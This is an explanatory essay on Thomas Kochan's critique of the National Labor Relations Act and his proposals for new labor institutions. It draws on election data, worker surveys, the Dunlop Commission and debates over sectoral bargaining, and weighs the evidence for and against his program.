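# Thomas Kochan's proposals for labor law reform and new labor institutions

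## US labor law and the failed attempts to reform it, 1935 to 2011

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), which Congress passed in 1935 during the Great Depression, gives most private-sector workers in the United States the right to form unions and bargain collectively over wages, hours and working conditions. Thomas Kochan, an emeritus professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued for decades that the Act no longer gives workers what it was meant to give them. He studies industrial relations, or how workers, unions and employers deal with one another. He has also mediated labor disputes, and in 1993 and 1994 he sat on the Dunlop Commission, a federal panel that looked for a new settlement between business and labor. On the podcast *The Work Goes On* (2023), from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, he said of labor law reform, "We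 failed at that", and cited that failure as one reason for the long fall in union membership.

### How the Act works

A union normally gains the right to represent workers by winning a vote. *The Eyes of the Needles* (Ferguson 2008) describes the steps. Organizers first collect signed cards from employees. They may petition for an election once they have cards from at least 30% of the group, although most wait until they have two-thirds or more. The petition goes to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act. The Board decides which jobs belong in the bargaining unit, the group the union would represent, and holds a secret ballot, on average within seven weeks. A union that wins a simple majority of the votes cast becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it, and the employer must bargain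 with it in good faith for at least a year. If the union loses, nobody in the unit has a representative.

The law requires employers and unions to bargain but not to agree, so a union can win its election and still never get a contract. It usually bargains with a single employer, often at a single site. Multi-employer bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract with several employers, requires the consent of the parties. In countries where unions and employers set terms for a whole industry, recognition of a union can bring a contract almost automatically, while a newly certified American union has to negotiate its terms from scratch.

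Employers fought majority rule and exclusive representation in 1935. Some proposed proportional representation instead, and the bill's supporters replied that this would fragment the labor movement (Costello and Brecher 1989, *Reforming Labor Law, Reforming Labor*). Parts of the left and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed majority rule too, because they expected established unions to use it to take control of newly organized workers.

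### Four defects

In *Worker Voice, Representation, and Implications for Public Policies* (2020), Kochan named four features of the Act that he considers ineffective or out of date. Employers can obstruct elections. The list of subjects they must bargain over is short. Workers who want a union get no representation if they fall short of a majority. The Act also does not provide for works councils (elected bodies that speak for all workers at a workplace or company) or for worker seats on company boards.

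Kochan's evidence on elections comes mainly from Ferguson, then a doctoral student at Kochan's institute at MIT. Ferguson was the first to combine the NLRB's files on election petitions with the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service's files on first-contract talks. This let him follow 22,382 organizing drives from 1999 to 2004 through each stage.

| Stage | Drives | Share of all petitions |
|---|---|---|
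| Petition filed | 22,382 | 100% |
| Election held | 14,615 | 65% |
| Election won | 8,155 | 36% |
| First contract within one year | about 3,180 | 14% |
| First contract within two years | about 4,600 | 21% |

The contract figures are projections, since Ferguson could match only 61% of the unions' victories to a record of negotiations.

Kochan reports the result as a 20% success rate that falls below 10% when someone files an unfair labor practice charge. Such a charge is a formal complaint that an employer has broken the Act, for instance by firing a union supporter. The 20% counts contracts reached within two years of the union's certification, while the lower figure counts only those reached within one, although Ferguson also sets the two side by side. After correcting for the likelihood that weak drives attract more charges, Ferguson estimated a 12.9% chance of a contract within one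 year for drives without a charge before the election and 9.1% for drives with one, a reduction of about 30%. Without the correction, the reduction would have been 58%.

Charges before the election made almost no difference to whether the union won, but they were associated with more petitions withdrawn before the vote and more trouble after it. Among unions that had won without an earlier charge, the estimated chance of a contract within a year was 41% if no charge followed certification and 9% if one did.

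Kochan infers that employers, with their consultants and lawyers, have the most say in whether workers get the union they want. The data support him fairly well for the stages before and after the ballot, but they do not show that employers caused every failure. Unions lost 6,460 of the elections held, and organizers probably withdrew many petitions because they expected to lose. The records also leave out drives that collapsed before anyone filed a petition and unions that employers recognized voluntarily, so the overall success rate could be higher or lower than Ferguson's.

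Samuel Estreicher, a professor of labor law at New York University, argues in *The Dunlop Report and the Future of Labor Law Reform* (1995) that unions declined mainly because deregulation and global competition ended their ability to impose the same terms on every firm in a market, while they kept offering workers the same kind of representation. He notes that about 70% of nonunion workers do not want conventional union representation. Kochan, in *Labor Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (1998), cited a similar figure but focused on the one nonunion worker in three who would prefer a union. A comparison with Canada, where the workers and managers are similar but the law is quite different, gives Kochan's position some support. Jacoby (1993), in *Reflections on Labor Law Reform and the Crisis of American Labor*, cites an estimate that differences in workers' demand for unions explain only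 29% of the gap in private-sector union membership between the two countries. He takes the rest as support for the view that employer resistance and a less favorable law hold American unions back.

The law requires a unionized employer to negotiate only over "mandatory" subjects of bargaining, chiefly wages, hours and working conditions, and this short list matters most when the employer changes its technology. Suppose a unionized grocery chain buys software that writes each week's schedule from forecasts of customer traffic. The chain generally need not negotiate over which vendor it picks or its instruction to the vendor to minimize labor costs. Once the program starts to cut some cashiers' hours and split other people's shifts, the union can demand bargaining over those effects, and may win more notice or a guaranteed number of hours. But it cannot insist on a different product or a design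 that gives weight to steady schedules, and by then the chain has already paid for the system. Kochan reads the law as unclear on whether the chain would also have to negotiate over the performance data that such software collects. Estreicher, who disagrees with Kochan about much else, also objects to letting the government decide which issues can hold up a deal.

Kochan criticized the majority requirement most sharply, writing in *Rethinking and Reframing U.S. Policy on Worker Voice and Representation* (2011) that "no rational organizational or legal scholar would invent such a system today". Some legal scholars, led by Charles Morris, held that the original Act had allowed unions to bargain for a minority of workers, and they asked the NLRB to restore the practice. Kochan thought this change alone would produce endless litigation and divide workforces. He wanted everyone to be free to join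 any union, association or network without retaliation, but he would still have required majority support for bargaining on behalf of employees.

The National Labor Relations Act bans company-dominated unions, which in effect prevents nonunion firms from setting up works councils. This ban became the hardest issue in the reform debates of the 1990s.

### Company unions and the Dunlop Commission

A company union is an organization that an employer creates or controls in place of an independent union. Many employers ran company unions in the 1920s and early 1930s. Senator Robert Wagner, who wrote the NLRA, conceded in 1934 that they had improved personal relations and discipline at work, but argued that they had failed to raise or standardize wages. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act prohibits them, and Wagner's wording also covers almost any other forum that management sets up and controls for two-way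 dealings with employees.

By the early 1990s a large share of American firms had problem-solving teams or employee committees, and some of these were clearly at risk of being ruled illegal. Estreicher describes the cases that alarmed employers. In December 1992 the NLRB ruled against Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts, because it had formed voluntary "action committees" to discuss absenteeism, attendance bonuses, pay progression and smoking rules. In 1993 the Board struck down safety and fitness committees at a unionized DuPont plant. Polaroid had already disbanded a committee system dating from 1949 after an employee complained to the Labor Department. Jacoby doubted that the ban held back many firms, because most nonunion employers did not see it as an obstacle to their programs.

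The Clinton administration set up the Commission on the Future of Worker-Management Relations in March 1993, chaired by John Dunlop, a Harvard economist and former secretary of labor. After 21 public hearings and 411 witnesses, the Dunlop Commission (1994) concluded that the law was not protecting workers' right to choose whether to have a union. It proposed elections within about two weeks of a petition, with legal disputes over the bargaining unit left until after the vote. The NLRB would have to seek prompt court orders against employers who punished union supporters. New unions and employers who could not agree on a first contract would get mediation and, in a few cases, binding arbitration. The Commission also wanted to narrow the Act's exclusion of supervisors and managers, because teamwork had spread their tasks through the workforce.

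The Commission proposed giving employers more freedom to run employee committees. A nonunion program would be legal even if it touched on pay and conditions, as long as this was "incidental" to a broader purpose such as quality or safety. The ban on company-dominated unions would stay, and the Polaroid committees would still have been illegal because they handled grievances and advised management on pay. Even so, Commission member Douglas Fraser, a former president of the United Auto Workers, wrote a separate statement defending section 8(a)(2), which he called a bulwark.

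Dunlop's strategy was for management to accept easier organizing in return for the changes it wanted. Management lost its reason to trade when Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, because it could now hope to get those changes without conceding anything. "Whatever deals there might have been are now off", said Jeffrey McGuinness of the Labor Policy Association, a lobby for large employers. Business also had substantive objections, and Estreicher gives several: a two-week campaign would leave small firms no time to answer the union, arbitrators would impose contracts in a system that rests on consent, and the "incidental" test was unworkable because a discussion of safety or staffing almost always turns into a discussion of working conditions. Troy, in *Sacred Cows and Trojan Horses*, dismissed most of the recommendations as a return to the 1930s.

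Labor had little reason to defend the package either. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had hoped that unions could win recognition through signed cards, without elections, and it feared that employers would use looser rules on committees to prevent organizing drives. After November it tried to limit the damage, and urged the Commission not to endorse anything that the new Congress might enact on its own. Earhart studied the hearing transcripts in *The Dunlop Commission* and concluded that business and labor both praised "cooperation" but meant irreconcilable things by it.

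The unions' objection to employer-run committees is serious. An employer who chooses the committee's topics and can dissolve it at will gives workers a hearing but no power, and may persuade them that they need nothing more. Jacoby thought the danger was smaller than in 1935 because workers had since learned a good deal about their rights. He also thought company-wide councils posed a risk to employers, because they turn scattered employees into an organized group that a union can recruit.

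In 1998 Kochan proposed a "two-track" labor law. An employer with real employee participation and a fair system for settling disputes could enter the first track. It would then be exempt from the limits in section 8(a)(2) and could meet workplace regulations through its own practices, as long as these protected workers at least as well as the regulations did. Employees would have a say in choosing their representatives and would get information, training and outside advice. Neutral arbitrators would hear complaints. An employer that broke the rules on union elections would be removed from the first track, and all firms outside that track would remain under the existing law.

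Kochan admitted that the first-track committees would be employer-dominated by the traditional definition. He reasoned that employers start nearly all workplace policies, and that the law should hold them to standards for how they design and run those policies. He added that his proposal would protect workers' free choice only if combined with faster elections and stiffer penalties. Enforcement is the weak point, because no agency would approve a plan in advance. The standards would therefore depend on complaints from employees who often had no union, although Kochan would have let them bring any representative they liked.

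### From repair to replacement

Kochan did not at first advocate a new statute. *The Transformation of American Industrial Relations*, the 1986 book he wrote with Harry Katz and Robert McKersie, analyzed the need for unions and managers to replace their arm's-length traditions with a more collaborative relationship. Three years later, when the United Auto Workers lost an election at the Nissan plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, he said that unions could not organize workers whom an employer paid competitively and managed well, and that they would keep declining unless they changed their role (quoted in Costello and Brecher).

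By 1998 he had concluded that "minor tinkering" with the Act would not be enough, because its faults were tied to those of employment law as a whole. The 2011 paper went further. Collaboration had not spread by itself, and a national survey that Kochan cites found that fewer than 10% of bargaining relationships had changed their practices as the innovators of the 1980s had hoped. He also listed distinctions in the Act that no longer matched how people work, such as the one between a firm's employees and its contractors. After a fatal explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Texas in 1989, a study for the federal safety agency traced accidents among contract workers to the host companies' failure to train and supervise them. A key reason was that the companies feared becoming legally responsible as co-employers.

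Congress took up significant reforms in 1977–78, the mid-1990s and 2009, but none became law. The first bill was meant largely to stop employers from stalling elections and first contracts. The last, the Employee Free Choice Act, would have let a union win recognition through signed cards from a majority of workers, raised penalties for violations and sent stalled first contracts to arbitration. Kochan thought the bill was unlikely to pass because of opposition to the card and arbitration provisions. He also blamed the unions' public feuds for making it harder for Congress and the administration to take reform seriously.

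Kochan wrote that the bill, even if it had passed, would have done little by itself to change how unions and managers worked together. He proposed keeping its aim of making organizing easier, adding a national council of business, labor and neutral experts to promote better practice, and requiring the secretary of labor to report to Congress on the results. He concluded more broadly that the country should stop making marginal changes to the NLRA and design a new policy that included several forms of representation alongside collective bargaining.

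The history does not show that a broader reform would fare better in Congress. The Dunlop Commission's broad package collapsed, and the narrower bill of 2009 later did too. Kochan's case for a new framework therefore depends on what it would achieve once in force. In 1998 he expected no legislation in the foreseeable future. In 2011 he called his own plan an "equal opportunity politically offensive proposal" and predicted that business, labor and government would each resist some part of it.

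## Worker power, technology and what workers say they want, 2012 to 2020

Kochan wants a new labor law partly because he thinks weak representation leaves workers with less money and less influence. He describes this loss as the breakdown of a "social contract at work", his term for what workers, employers and society expect of and owe one another. Under the postwar contract, pay rose along with productivity, the value that an average hour of work produces. In his 2020 paper on worker voice, Kochan argued that this contract held until the mid-1970s and has since failed. He called for a new one, under which workers would help decide how employers use technology and share in the results.

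Kochan starts from the gap between pay and productivity growth, and he counts unions' declining bargaining power as one of several causes. He also argues that technology's effects on jobs depend on how people design and use it. A hospital can set up a records system to give nurses more discretion or to time each of their tasks, and the choice largely depends on who takes part in the decision. Employers do not have to notify workers of new technology, as Kochan complained in MIT News' *Thomas Kochan on new policies to shape work of the future* (2020). Workers without power therefore risk both getting technology that serves other people's interests and receiving a smaller share of the gains.

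This argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that voice increases the gains from technology, because workers know things about their jobs that engineers and managers do not, and technology works better when workers help design it. The second is that power determines how those gains are divided. Kochan defines voice as an effort to have a say, and power as the ability to get an employer to do what it would not do on its own. In the earlier example of a grocery chain that buys scheduling software, the cashiers may know that the forecasts miss the rush before a local football game, and the chain would lose fewer sales if it asked them. But the chain could listen to the cashiers and still keep all of the extra money. A strong union could win its members a raise from the software's gains even if nobody had discussed the system with them.

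Kochan's own account of the first claim is mixed. He concedes that adversarial labor relations often led to rigid work rules and resistance to change, which held back productivity. In *Unions, worker voice, and management practices*, Kochan and Kimball (2019) reviewed the effects of unions on company performance and stressed the variations in quality. More recently, Gallup reported that employees with more influence over the adoption of new technology are more likely to be highly satisfied with their jobs. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they are more productive, and good employers may simply offer both more influence and more satisfying jobs.

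### Pay, productivity and the decline of unions

Kochan's chart for the second claim comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to unions. It compares output per hour in the whole economy, after depreciation, with the average hourly pay and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the private-sector workforce. According to the July 2026 update of EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, productivity rose 93% and pay rose 34% between the end of 1979 and the first quarter of 2026.

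Kochan writes that pay has stagnated since the 1980s, which fits the years up to 1996 much better than the years since. From the end of 1979 to the end of 1996, productivity rose 19% and pay fell by about 1%. Since then, productivity has risen 62% and pay 36%. Union membership was shrinking in both periods, so something other than unions must explain why pay began to grow again. Pay did not quite keep up with productivity before 1979 either. According to the American Federation of Teachers article *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, typical pay grew 83% as much as productivity in the three decades after World War II, and about 43% as much since.

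Critics reply that the size of the gap between pay and productivity depends on how one measures it. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, argued in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that economists should count benefits as pay and adjust pay for inflation with the same price index they use for output. On that basis, pay had stayed close to productivity since 1970. The choice of index matters because consumer prices have risen faster than the prices of what American businesses sell, so a firm can pay workers the same share of its revenue while their pay buys less.

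EPI already counts benefits, and it designed its productivity measure to capture the potential growth in living standards. It attributes the whole gap in its chart to inequality, with some of the money going to profits and some to highly paid employees. Feldstein averaged the pay of all employees, including executives, so the share that went to highly paid employees doesn't appear as a gap in his figures. His result is compatible with typical workers having fallen behind. But it complicates Kochan's account, because some of the gains that typical workers missed went to better-paid employees rather than owners.

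Owners have gained as well. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits was the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). GDN Online, a news site, reported that output was growing faster than wages in a productivity boom, and listed weaker unions and globalization among the causes of the longer decline. The record low fits Kochan's argument, but a national figure doesn't show how much of the decline weak bargaining caused.

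In *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) assembled surveys going back to 1936, mainly from Gallup, with about 980,000 respondents. Earlier researchers had little data on individual union members from before 1973. They found that union households at the mid-century peak were much less educated than other households and more likely to be nonwhite. Union households nevertheless earned a premium of roughly 10% to 22% across the decades. A premium that goes to people who would otherwise earn less reduces income inequality.

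It is harder to show that unions caused the narrowing, since a booming economy might have helped both unions and low earners. Farber and colleagues used two events that raised membership for political reasons, the legalization of unions in 1935 and the work of the War Labor Board during the Second World War. This method and several others gave similar results, and they concluded that unions explain a significant share of the dramatic fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. The Las Vegas Sun, covering an earlier version of the study, reported that unions held inequality down far beyond their own membership, although the researchers could not pinpoint how.

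That is good evidence for what unions did as they grew. For the period of decline, Western and Rosenfeld, in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011), attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality from 1973 to 2007 to the shrinking of unions, when they included the effect on nonunion pay. Their estimate supports Kochan's description of union decline as a contributing factor and leaves most of the growth in inequality to other causes. EPI's own list of causes includes high unemployment, a weak minimum wage, lower taxes on top incomes and deregulation. Some of these also weakened unions, so it is hard to measure each cause's share.

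Automation is the rival explanation that matters most for Kochan's case. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo traced 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure over four decades to workers who had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated rapidly. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), they argued that employers tend to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, because automating those jobs saves the most money. Successful bargaining can create such jobs, so a union that wins high wages but has no say over technology may give the employer a reason to replace its members. This is perhaps the best argument for Kochan's view that workers need both power and voice.

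### The 2017 survey

In 2017, Kochan and three colleagues asked a representative sample of nearly 4,000 workers whether they wanted more say at work and whether they wanted it from unions, neither of which the evidence above shows. *Worker Voice in America* (Kochan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. For each of a long list of workplace issues, it compares the influence respondents said they had with the influence they thought they ought to have. The "voice gap" on an issue is the share of workers who reported having less influence than they thought they ought to have.

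A majority of workers reported a gap on benefits, compensation, promotions, job security, respect, protection against abuse, and new technology. Between a third and a half reported one on training, safety, discrimination, and their organization's values, product quality, and way of resolving conflicts. The largest gaps reached about 60%, according to MIT Sloan.

The voice gap measures how many people are dissatisfied, not how much more influence they want or what they would give up for it. It can also grow because expectations rise, and Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found a clear case of this in *The Worker Voice Gap*. They used the American Job Quality Study, which surveyed about 18,000 workers in 2025 and 2026 (Upjohn Institute, *New American Job Quality Study findings to be presented at LERA*). Nearly three-quarters of workers wanted more voice than they had over pay, working conditions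 and new technology. Workers with a union felt they had more influence over pay than nonunion workers did, but reported larger gaps over working conditions and technology, partly because they wanted more input.

Unions, then, seem to deliver on pay without closing the gap on technology. The 2026 paper also found that workers with larger gaps were less satisfied, more anxious and more likely to feel physically unsafe, even after controlling for occupation, industry and many other differences. These are correlations, and a bad job can cause both anxiety and the wish for more say.

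The 2017 survey also repeated a question from surveys in 1977 and 1995 about whether workers would vote for a union if their workplace held an election. About a third of nonunion workers said yes in each of the earlier surveys, and 48% did in 2017. That year, 83% of union members said they would vote to keep their union. The increase among nonunion workers weakens Estreicher's point that about 70% of them did not want conventional representation, though that was a fair reading of opinion in the 1990s.

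Kochan combines the two figures to estimate that over half the workforce would like to have a union. Membership stood at about 10.5% of workers in 2018, so the sum is:

(0.105 × 83%) + (0.895 × 48%) = 8.7% + 43.0% = 51.7%

The majority is narrow. If 46% of nonunion workers had said yes instead of 48%, the total would have been just under 50%. A national majority is also not enough for unions to win representation, because they have to win it workplace by workplace. If the 48% were spread evenly across nonunion workplaces, unions would narrowly lose every election. In practice support clusters, so many workplaces would have large majorities in favor and many others large majorities against.

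Kochan took the result as a sign that workers wanted something to fill a void, and added that "exactly what they expect unions to do is an open question." Few respondents had experience with or knowledge of the newer alternatives to unions.

### The choice experiment

The second survey tried to find out what kind of organization workers would join. NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, ran it in the fall of 2018 with 4,203 workers, leaving out owners and top executives. The researchers described it first in a working paper, Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan (2019), in *How U.S. Workers Think About Workplace Democracy*, and then in a journal article, Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan (2020), in *What Forms of Representation Do American Workers Want?*

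They used a choice experiment, or conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to learn which features sell a product. Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary labor organizations and picked the one in each pair they would be more likely to join. Each organization had nine characteristics, including its dues, whether it bargained, what services it offered and whether it threatened strikes. A computer set each characteristic at random, so across more than 33,000 descriptions, the organizations that bargained were on average the same in every other respect as those that did not. Any difference in how often workers picked them must therefore come from the bargaining. For example, if workers chose organizations with bargaining 53% of the time and those without it 41% of the time, the effect of bargaining would be 12 percentage points.

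| Feature | Compared with | Effect on being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Portable health insurance and retirement savings | No extra benefits | more than +16 |
| Bargaining over pay, hours and conditions | No bargaining | more than +12 |
| Extra unemployment benefits, training or job-search help | No extra benefits | about +12 |
| Voluntary dues, or dues only for those who get benefits | Compulsory dues | nearly +10 |
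| Discounts on products | No extra benefits | about +8 |
| Legal representation | No legal help | about +5 to +6 |
| Working with management to improve how people do their jobs | No such role | about +5 |
| Advising top managers, sitting on a joint committee or on the board | No such role | +3 to +4 |
| Threatening strikes if needed | Never doing so | about −3 |
| Campaigning for pro-worker politicians | No politics | about −3 |

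Workers were still strongly attracted to bargaining, about equally whether it covered one employer, only dues-paying members, or a whole industry and region. Campaigning for policies such as a higher minimum wage neither attracted nor repelled them. The appeal of services fits the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that rational workers would let others pay for a union, because they get the negotiated raise either way. Unions therefore need to offer something that only members receive, he argued. He also thought such benefits lose their appeal when the government provides them. Part of the 16 points may thus reflect the fact that Americans' health insurance depends heavily on having the right job.

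The results for technology give Kochan's proposals less support. The descriptions of the advisory role, the joint committee and the board seat all mentioned decisions about "how to use technology", and these features added only 3 to 4 points. A majority of workers in 2017 felt they had too little say over technology, but a formal say over it raised an organization's appeal about a quarter as much as portable insurance did. The wording also combined decisions about technology with decisions about opening and closing plants, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a say over technology.

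The strike result is a problem because a credible threat to stop work is the traditional source of a union's power, and Kochan argues that power determines how the gains are divided. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that workers like what a strong union can win but dislike two of the main ways it becomes strong. Manual and service workers, and people with less influence at work, were more favorable than average to strike threats and collective bargaining. College graduates were more put off by strikes and keener on working with management. Democrats and Republicans wanted much the same things, except that Democrats were far more willing to accept strikes and union involvement in politics.

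Respondents also chose the monthly dues they would pay to each organization on a salary of $50,000, from nothing to $400. Bargaining and benefits again raised the amount, especially industry-wide bargaining. Strike threats did not lower it, and it made no difference whether dues were voluntary or compulsory. The researchers then used these results to rank the possible combinations of features. A typical organization with industry-wide bargaining, portable insurance and a seat on the board ranked above 91% of them, even though some versions of it also used strikes or compulsory dues. Kochan concludes that opposition to strikes matters less in such organizations. But the ranking adds up the separate effects of each feature, so it shows that popular features outweigh an unpopular one, not that workers mind strikes less when they come with bargaining and insurance.

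Few existing organizations combine these things. Kochan describes groups outside traditional bargaining, including 226 worker centers, which mostly help immigrants and low-wage workers recover unpaid wages, and the Fight for $15, which has won higher minimum wages in several states and cities. Some of them benefit from not being covered by the NLRA. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group, pressures the retailers that buy the crops, which the NLRA would forbid if it covered the group. But none of these groups has matched the power that unions once had through collective bargaining, or found a steady income that does not depend on foundations. In the experiment, an organization that did not bargain was at a disadvantage of more than 12 points.

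The experiment shows which features make an organization more attractive, but it cannot show how many people would sign up. Respondents had to pick one organization from every pair, so the imaginary organizations were chosen half the time on average, and would have been even if every respondent had disliked them all. Reporting the results as effects on the probability that a worker would "join" tends to obscure this limit. The descriptions also gave no price for portable insurance, which a real organization would have to fund.

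Neither survey measures how a campaign would affect workers' support. The authors point out that many workers had probably never thought seriously about such organizations, and that a good organizing campaign could change their minds, including about strikes. An employer's campaign can change them in the other direction. Ferguson's records of real elections give some idea of how far support can fall. Unions lost 44% of the elections held, although most organizers had waited for cards from two-thirds of the workers, and a signed card is a firmer commitment than a survey answer.

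## The 2020 reform program, sectoral bargaining and support for organizing, 2020 to 2026

The program Kochan built on these surveys would make unions easier to form and give legal standing to other kinds of organization. He set it out in his 2020 paper on worker voice, which he wrote for an MIT task force on the future of work, and added some details in his interview with MIT News.

| Proposal | The law in 2020 | What would change |
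|---|---|---|
| Organizing and first contracts | Weak penalties; a duty to bargain but not to agree | Simpler elections, stiffer penalties for firing union supporters, mediation and arbitration when first-contract talks stall |
| Minority unions | No representation without a majority | Rights for workers to deal with their employer as a group without a majority |
| Technology | A duty to bargain only over its effects | Advance notice, and a right to discuss the design before the employer introduces it |
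| Regional and sectoral forums | Bargaining across employers needs their consent | Public support for such bargaining, probably through wage boards |
| Works councils and board seats | An effective bar on councils in nonunion firms; no provision for board seats | Elected councils, workplace committees and worker directors, open to managers and supervisors too |
| Workers outside the NLRA | No protection under the Act for contractors, farmworkers or domestic workers | Protection from retaliation for everyone who takes collective action |
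| Labor-management cooperation | Few partnerships, and little public effort to spread them | Money for the Labor Department to promote them, with the secretary accountable to Congress |

Kochan described most of these changes in a sentence or two. He did not say how many workers could demand a works council, how many board seats they would fill or how large the penalties should be, so it is hard to estimate what the program would cost employers.

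First-contract arbitration would do the most to change how employers behave after losing an election. An employer that stalls for a year can hope that support for the union fades, but it gains little by stalling if an arbitrator will write the contract anyway. In *Labor Law Reform for the Long Haul* (2025), Estreicher accepts that unions fail to reach a first contract about half the time and that the NLRB cannot deter employers who break the law. He still opposes arbitration, because the arbitrator would take the terms from other firms in other circumstances. He would instead charge legal fees and fixed penalties to a side that made no serious effort to agree. He would also make it easier to get fired union supporters reinstated quickly and give unions access to break rooms once they had 30% support.

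Estreicher chose changes that he thought both parties could support, so that the law would stop changing with each administration. But his penalties would not apply to an employer that attends every meeting, bargains hard and lawfully refuses the union's terms. Arbitration would apply to that employer, but a contract can have hundreds of provisions, and the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Labor Law Needs a 21st-Century Update* (2025) warns that arbitrators who rush through them could cause job losses or put companies out of business.

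By 2020 Kochan had softened his insistence on majority support for bargaining. That year he listed rights for minority unions as a possible reform, but he wrote only that workers should be able to "engage" their employer, which may not require the employer to bargain with them.

His proposal would involve unions earlier in decisions about technology. The grocery chain in the earlier example would have to tell the union about the scheduling software and discuss its design before putting it in place, though it could still turn down the union's requests. UNITE HERE, the hotel and food-service union, had already negotiated advance notice, a voice in early design, and training with Marriott, Hilton and Las Vegas casinos. Strong unions can evidently win such terms under present law, so the change would matter most to unions that cannot get an employer to discuss technology.

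Estreicher also wants to loosen the ban on company-dominated unions, but for committees set up by the employer. Under his wording, an employer could discuss pay with such a committee as long as it suspended the committee when workers petitioned for a union election. Kochan wanted employees to elect their councils, which would make the councils more independent. But even an elected council has little power unless some decisions require its consent, and Kochan named no such decisions.

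The program barely addresses portable benefits, the feature that attracted workers most in the choice experiment. Kochan left open whether health insurance should stay tied to a job, move with the worker or come from the government.

The COVID-19 pandemic led Kochan to also propose a national workforce council, with members from government, business and labor. It would oversee safety practices, retraining and the movement of workers into short-staffed services. He modeled it on the war labor boards of the two world wars and the Korean War. States and industries would have their own councils, and firms would have to give workers some kind of forum to qualify for further federal aid.

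### Sectoral bargaining and wage boards

Kochan gave two reasons for setting standards across a whole industry, and both concern what a firm loses by acting alone. The first is that a firm can lose the workers it trains. A bakery that trains a pastry cook bears the full cost, and a rival can then hire the cook away for a slightly higher wage, so each bakery trains fewer people than the industry needs. If an agreement makes every bakery pay into a common training fund, the rival has paid its share. Unions and employers already run many apprenticeship programs jointly across an industry.

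His other reason is pay. Suppose a laundry spends $100,000 a month, of which $40,000 is labor, and agrees to a 10% raise. Labor now costs $44,000 and the total is $104,000, so costs have risen by 4%:

0.40 × 10% = 4%

The laundry must accept a lower profit or charge more than its rivals. If a rule requires every laundry in the area to raise wages by 10%, similar laundries all face the same 4% increase in costs, and none loses customers to the others because of it.

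The rule protects a firm only against covered competitors with similar costs. Hotels could still buy washing machines and do their own laundry. A more automated laundry, where labor is 25% of costs, would have a cost increase of only 2.5%, giving it an advantage over the first laundry. A sector-wide raise can therefore encourage automation, which is a reason to combine it with Kochan's proposals on technology.

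Kochan did not expect employers to bargain together voluntarily, because few firms in most American industries have a union, and a nonunion firm has no reason to join talks that would raise its costs. He concluded that the government would probably have to start the process with a wage board, a body of government, employer and worker members that sets minimum standards. New York had used one for fast food. He thought boards would be especially suited to setting minimum standards and the criteria for awarding government contracts.

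One weakness of a wage board compared with a union contract is that the government's members have the deciding vote when employers and workers disagree, so the result depends on who holds office. Andrias still defends a large role for the state in *The New Labor Law* (2016). She argues that firm-by-firm bargaining does not fit an economy of franchises and subcontractors, and wants unions to bargain in public for all workers in a sector.

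California's fast-food industry shows how a campaign for sectoral bargaining can fall short. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) began a campaign there in 2021 for sectoral bargaining and for making chains such as McDonald's liable for violations by their franchisees. According to Phenomenal World's *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (2026), the industry accepted a Fast Food Council and a $20 minimum wage to get rid of the liability clause. By September 2026 the council had not met for over a year because the governor had not appointed a chair, so workers still had the higher minimum wage but no working forum for raising other issues.

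Estimates of the $20 wage's effect on employment differ. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, of the University of California, Berkeley, found in *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California* (2024) that the $20 minimum raised pay without reducing employment. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer, in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (2025), found that California's fast-food employment fell 2.7% relative to the rest of the country in the year after the law's enactment, or 3.2% after they adjusted for earlier trends. They put the loss at about 18,000 jobs. The estimated effect depends on what one assumes California's restaurants would have done without the law. Because the legislature set the $20 wage itself, neither estimate provides much evidence about bargaining.

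The Heritage Foundation objects to "one-size-fits-all contracts," arguing that workers now value flexibility and independence. This objection is stronger against uniform schedules or job rules than against a wage floor, which any firm may exceed. Workers in the choice experiment also found industry-wide bargaining about as attractive as bargaining with a single employer.

In *Clean Slate for Worker Power* (2020), Block and Sachs proposed a stronger form of sectoral bargaining. Their plan came out of a Harvard Law School project with more than 70 participants. A worker organization that had signed up 5,000 workers in a sector, or 10% if that was fewer, could require the secretary of labor to set up a bargaining panel. The agreement would bind every firm in the sector, subject to the secretary's approval. In a sector of a million workers, an organization with 0.5% of them could start talks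 for the whole sector.

Clean Slate would also give workers 40% of board seats, and a works council wherever three workers asked for one. It would protect short strikes and bar employers from permanently replacing strikers, while Kochan proposed no change to the law on strikes. That omission may make his program more acceptable to employers, but it would leave unions with less power in the negotiations the program made possible.

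### Worker groups and the "union curious"

Kochan called changing labor law "highly controversial and difficult", and he also studied what workers were doing without new legislation. In 2020 he described groups such as the Freelancers Union, which reported 350,000 members, and Organization United for Respect, which helped employees of the bankrupt chain Toys "R" Us negotiate severance pay. Few such groups can support themselves, and some rely on an established union. The International Association of Machinists, for example, supports a lobstermen's cooperative in Maine and the Independent Drivers Guild in New York. Despite that support, many people who organize rideshare drivers regard the guild as a company union rather than an independent one, Phenomenal World reported.

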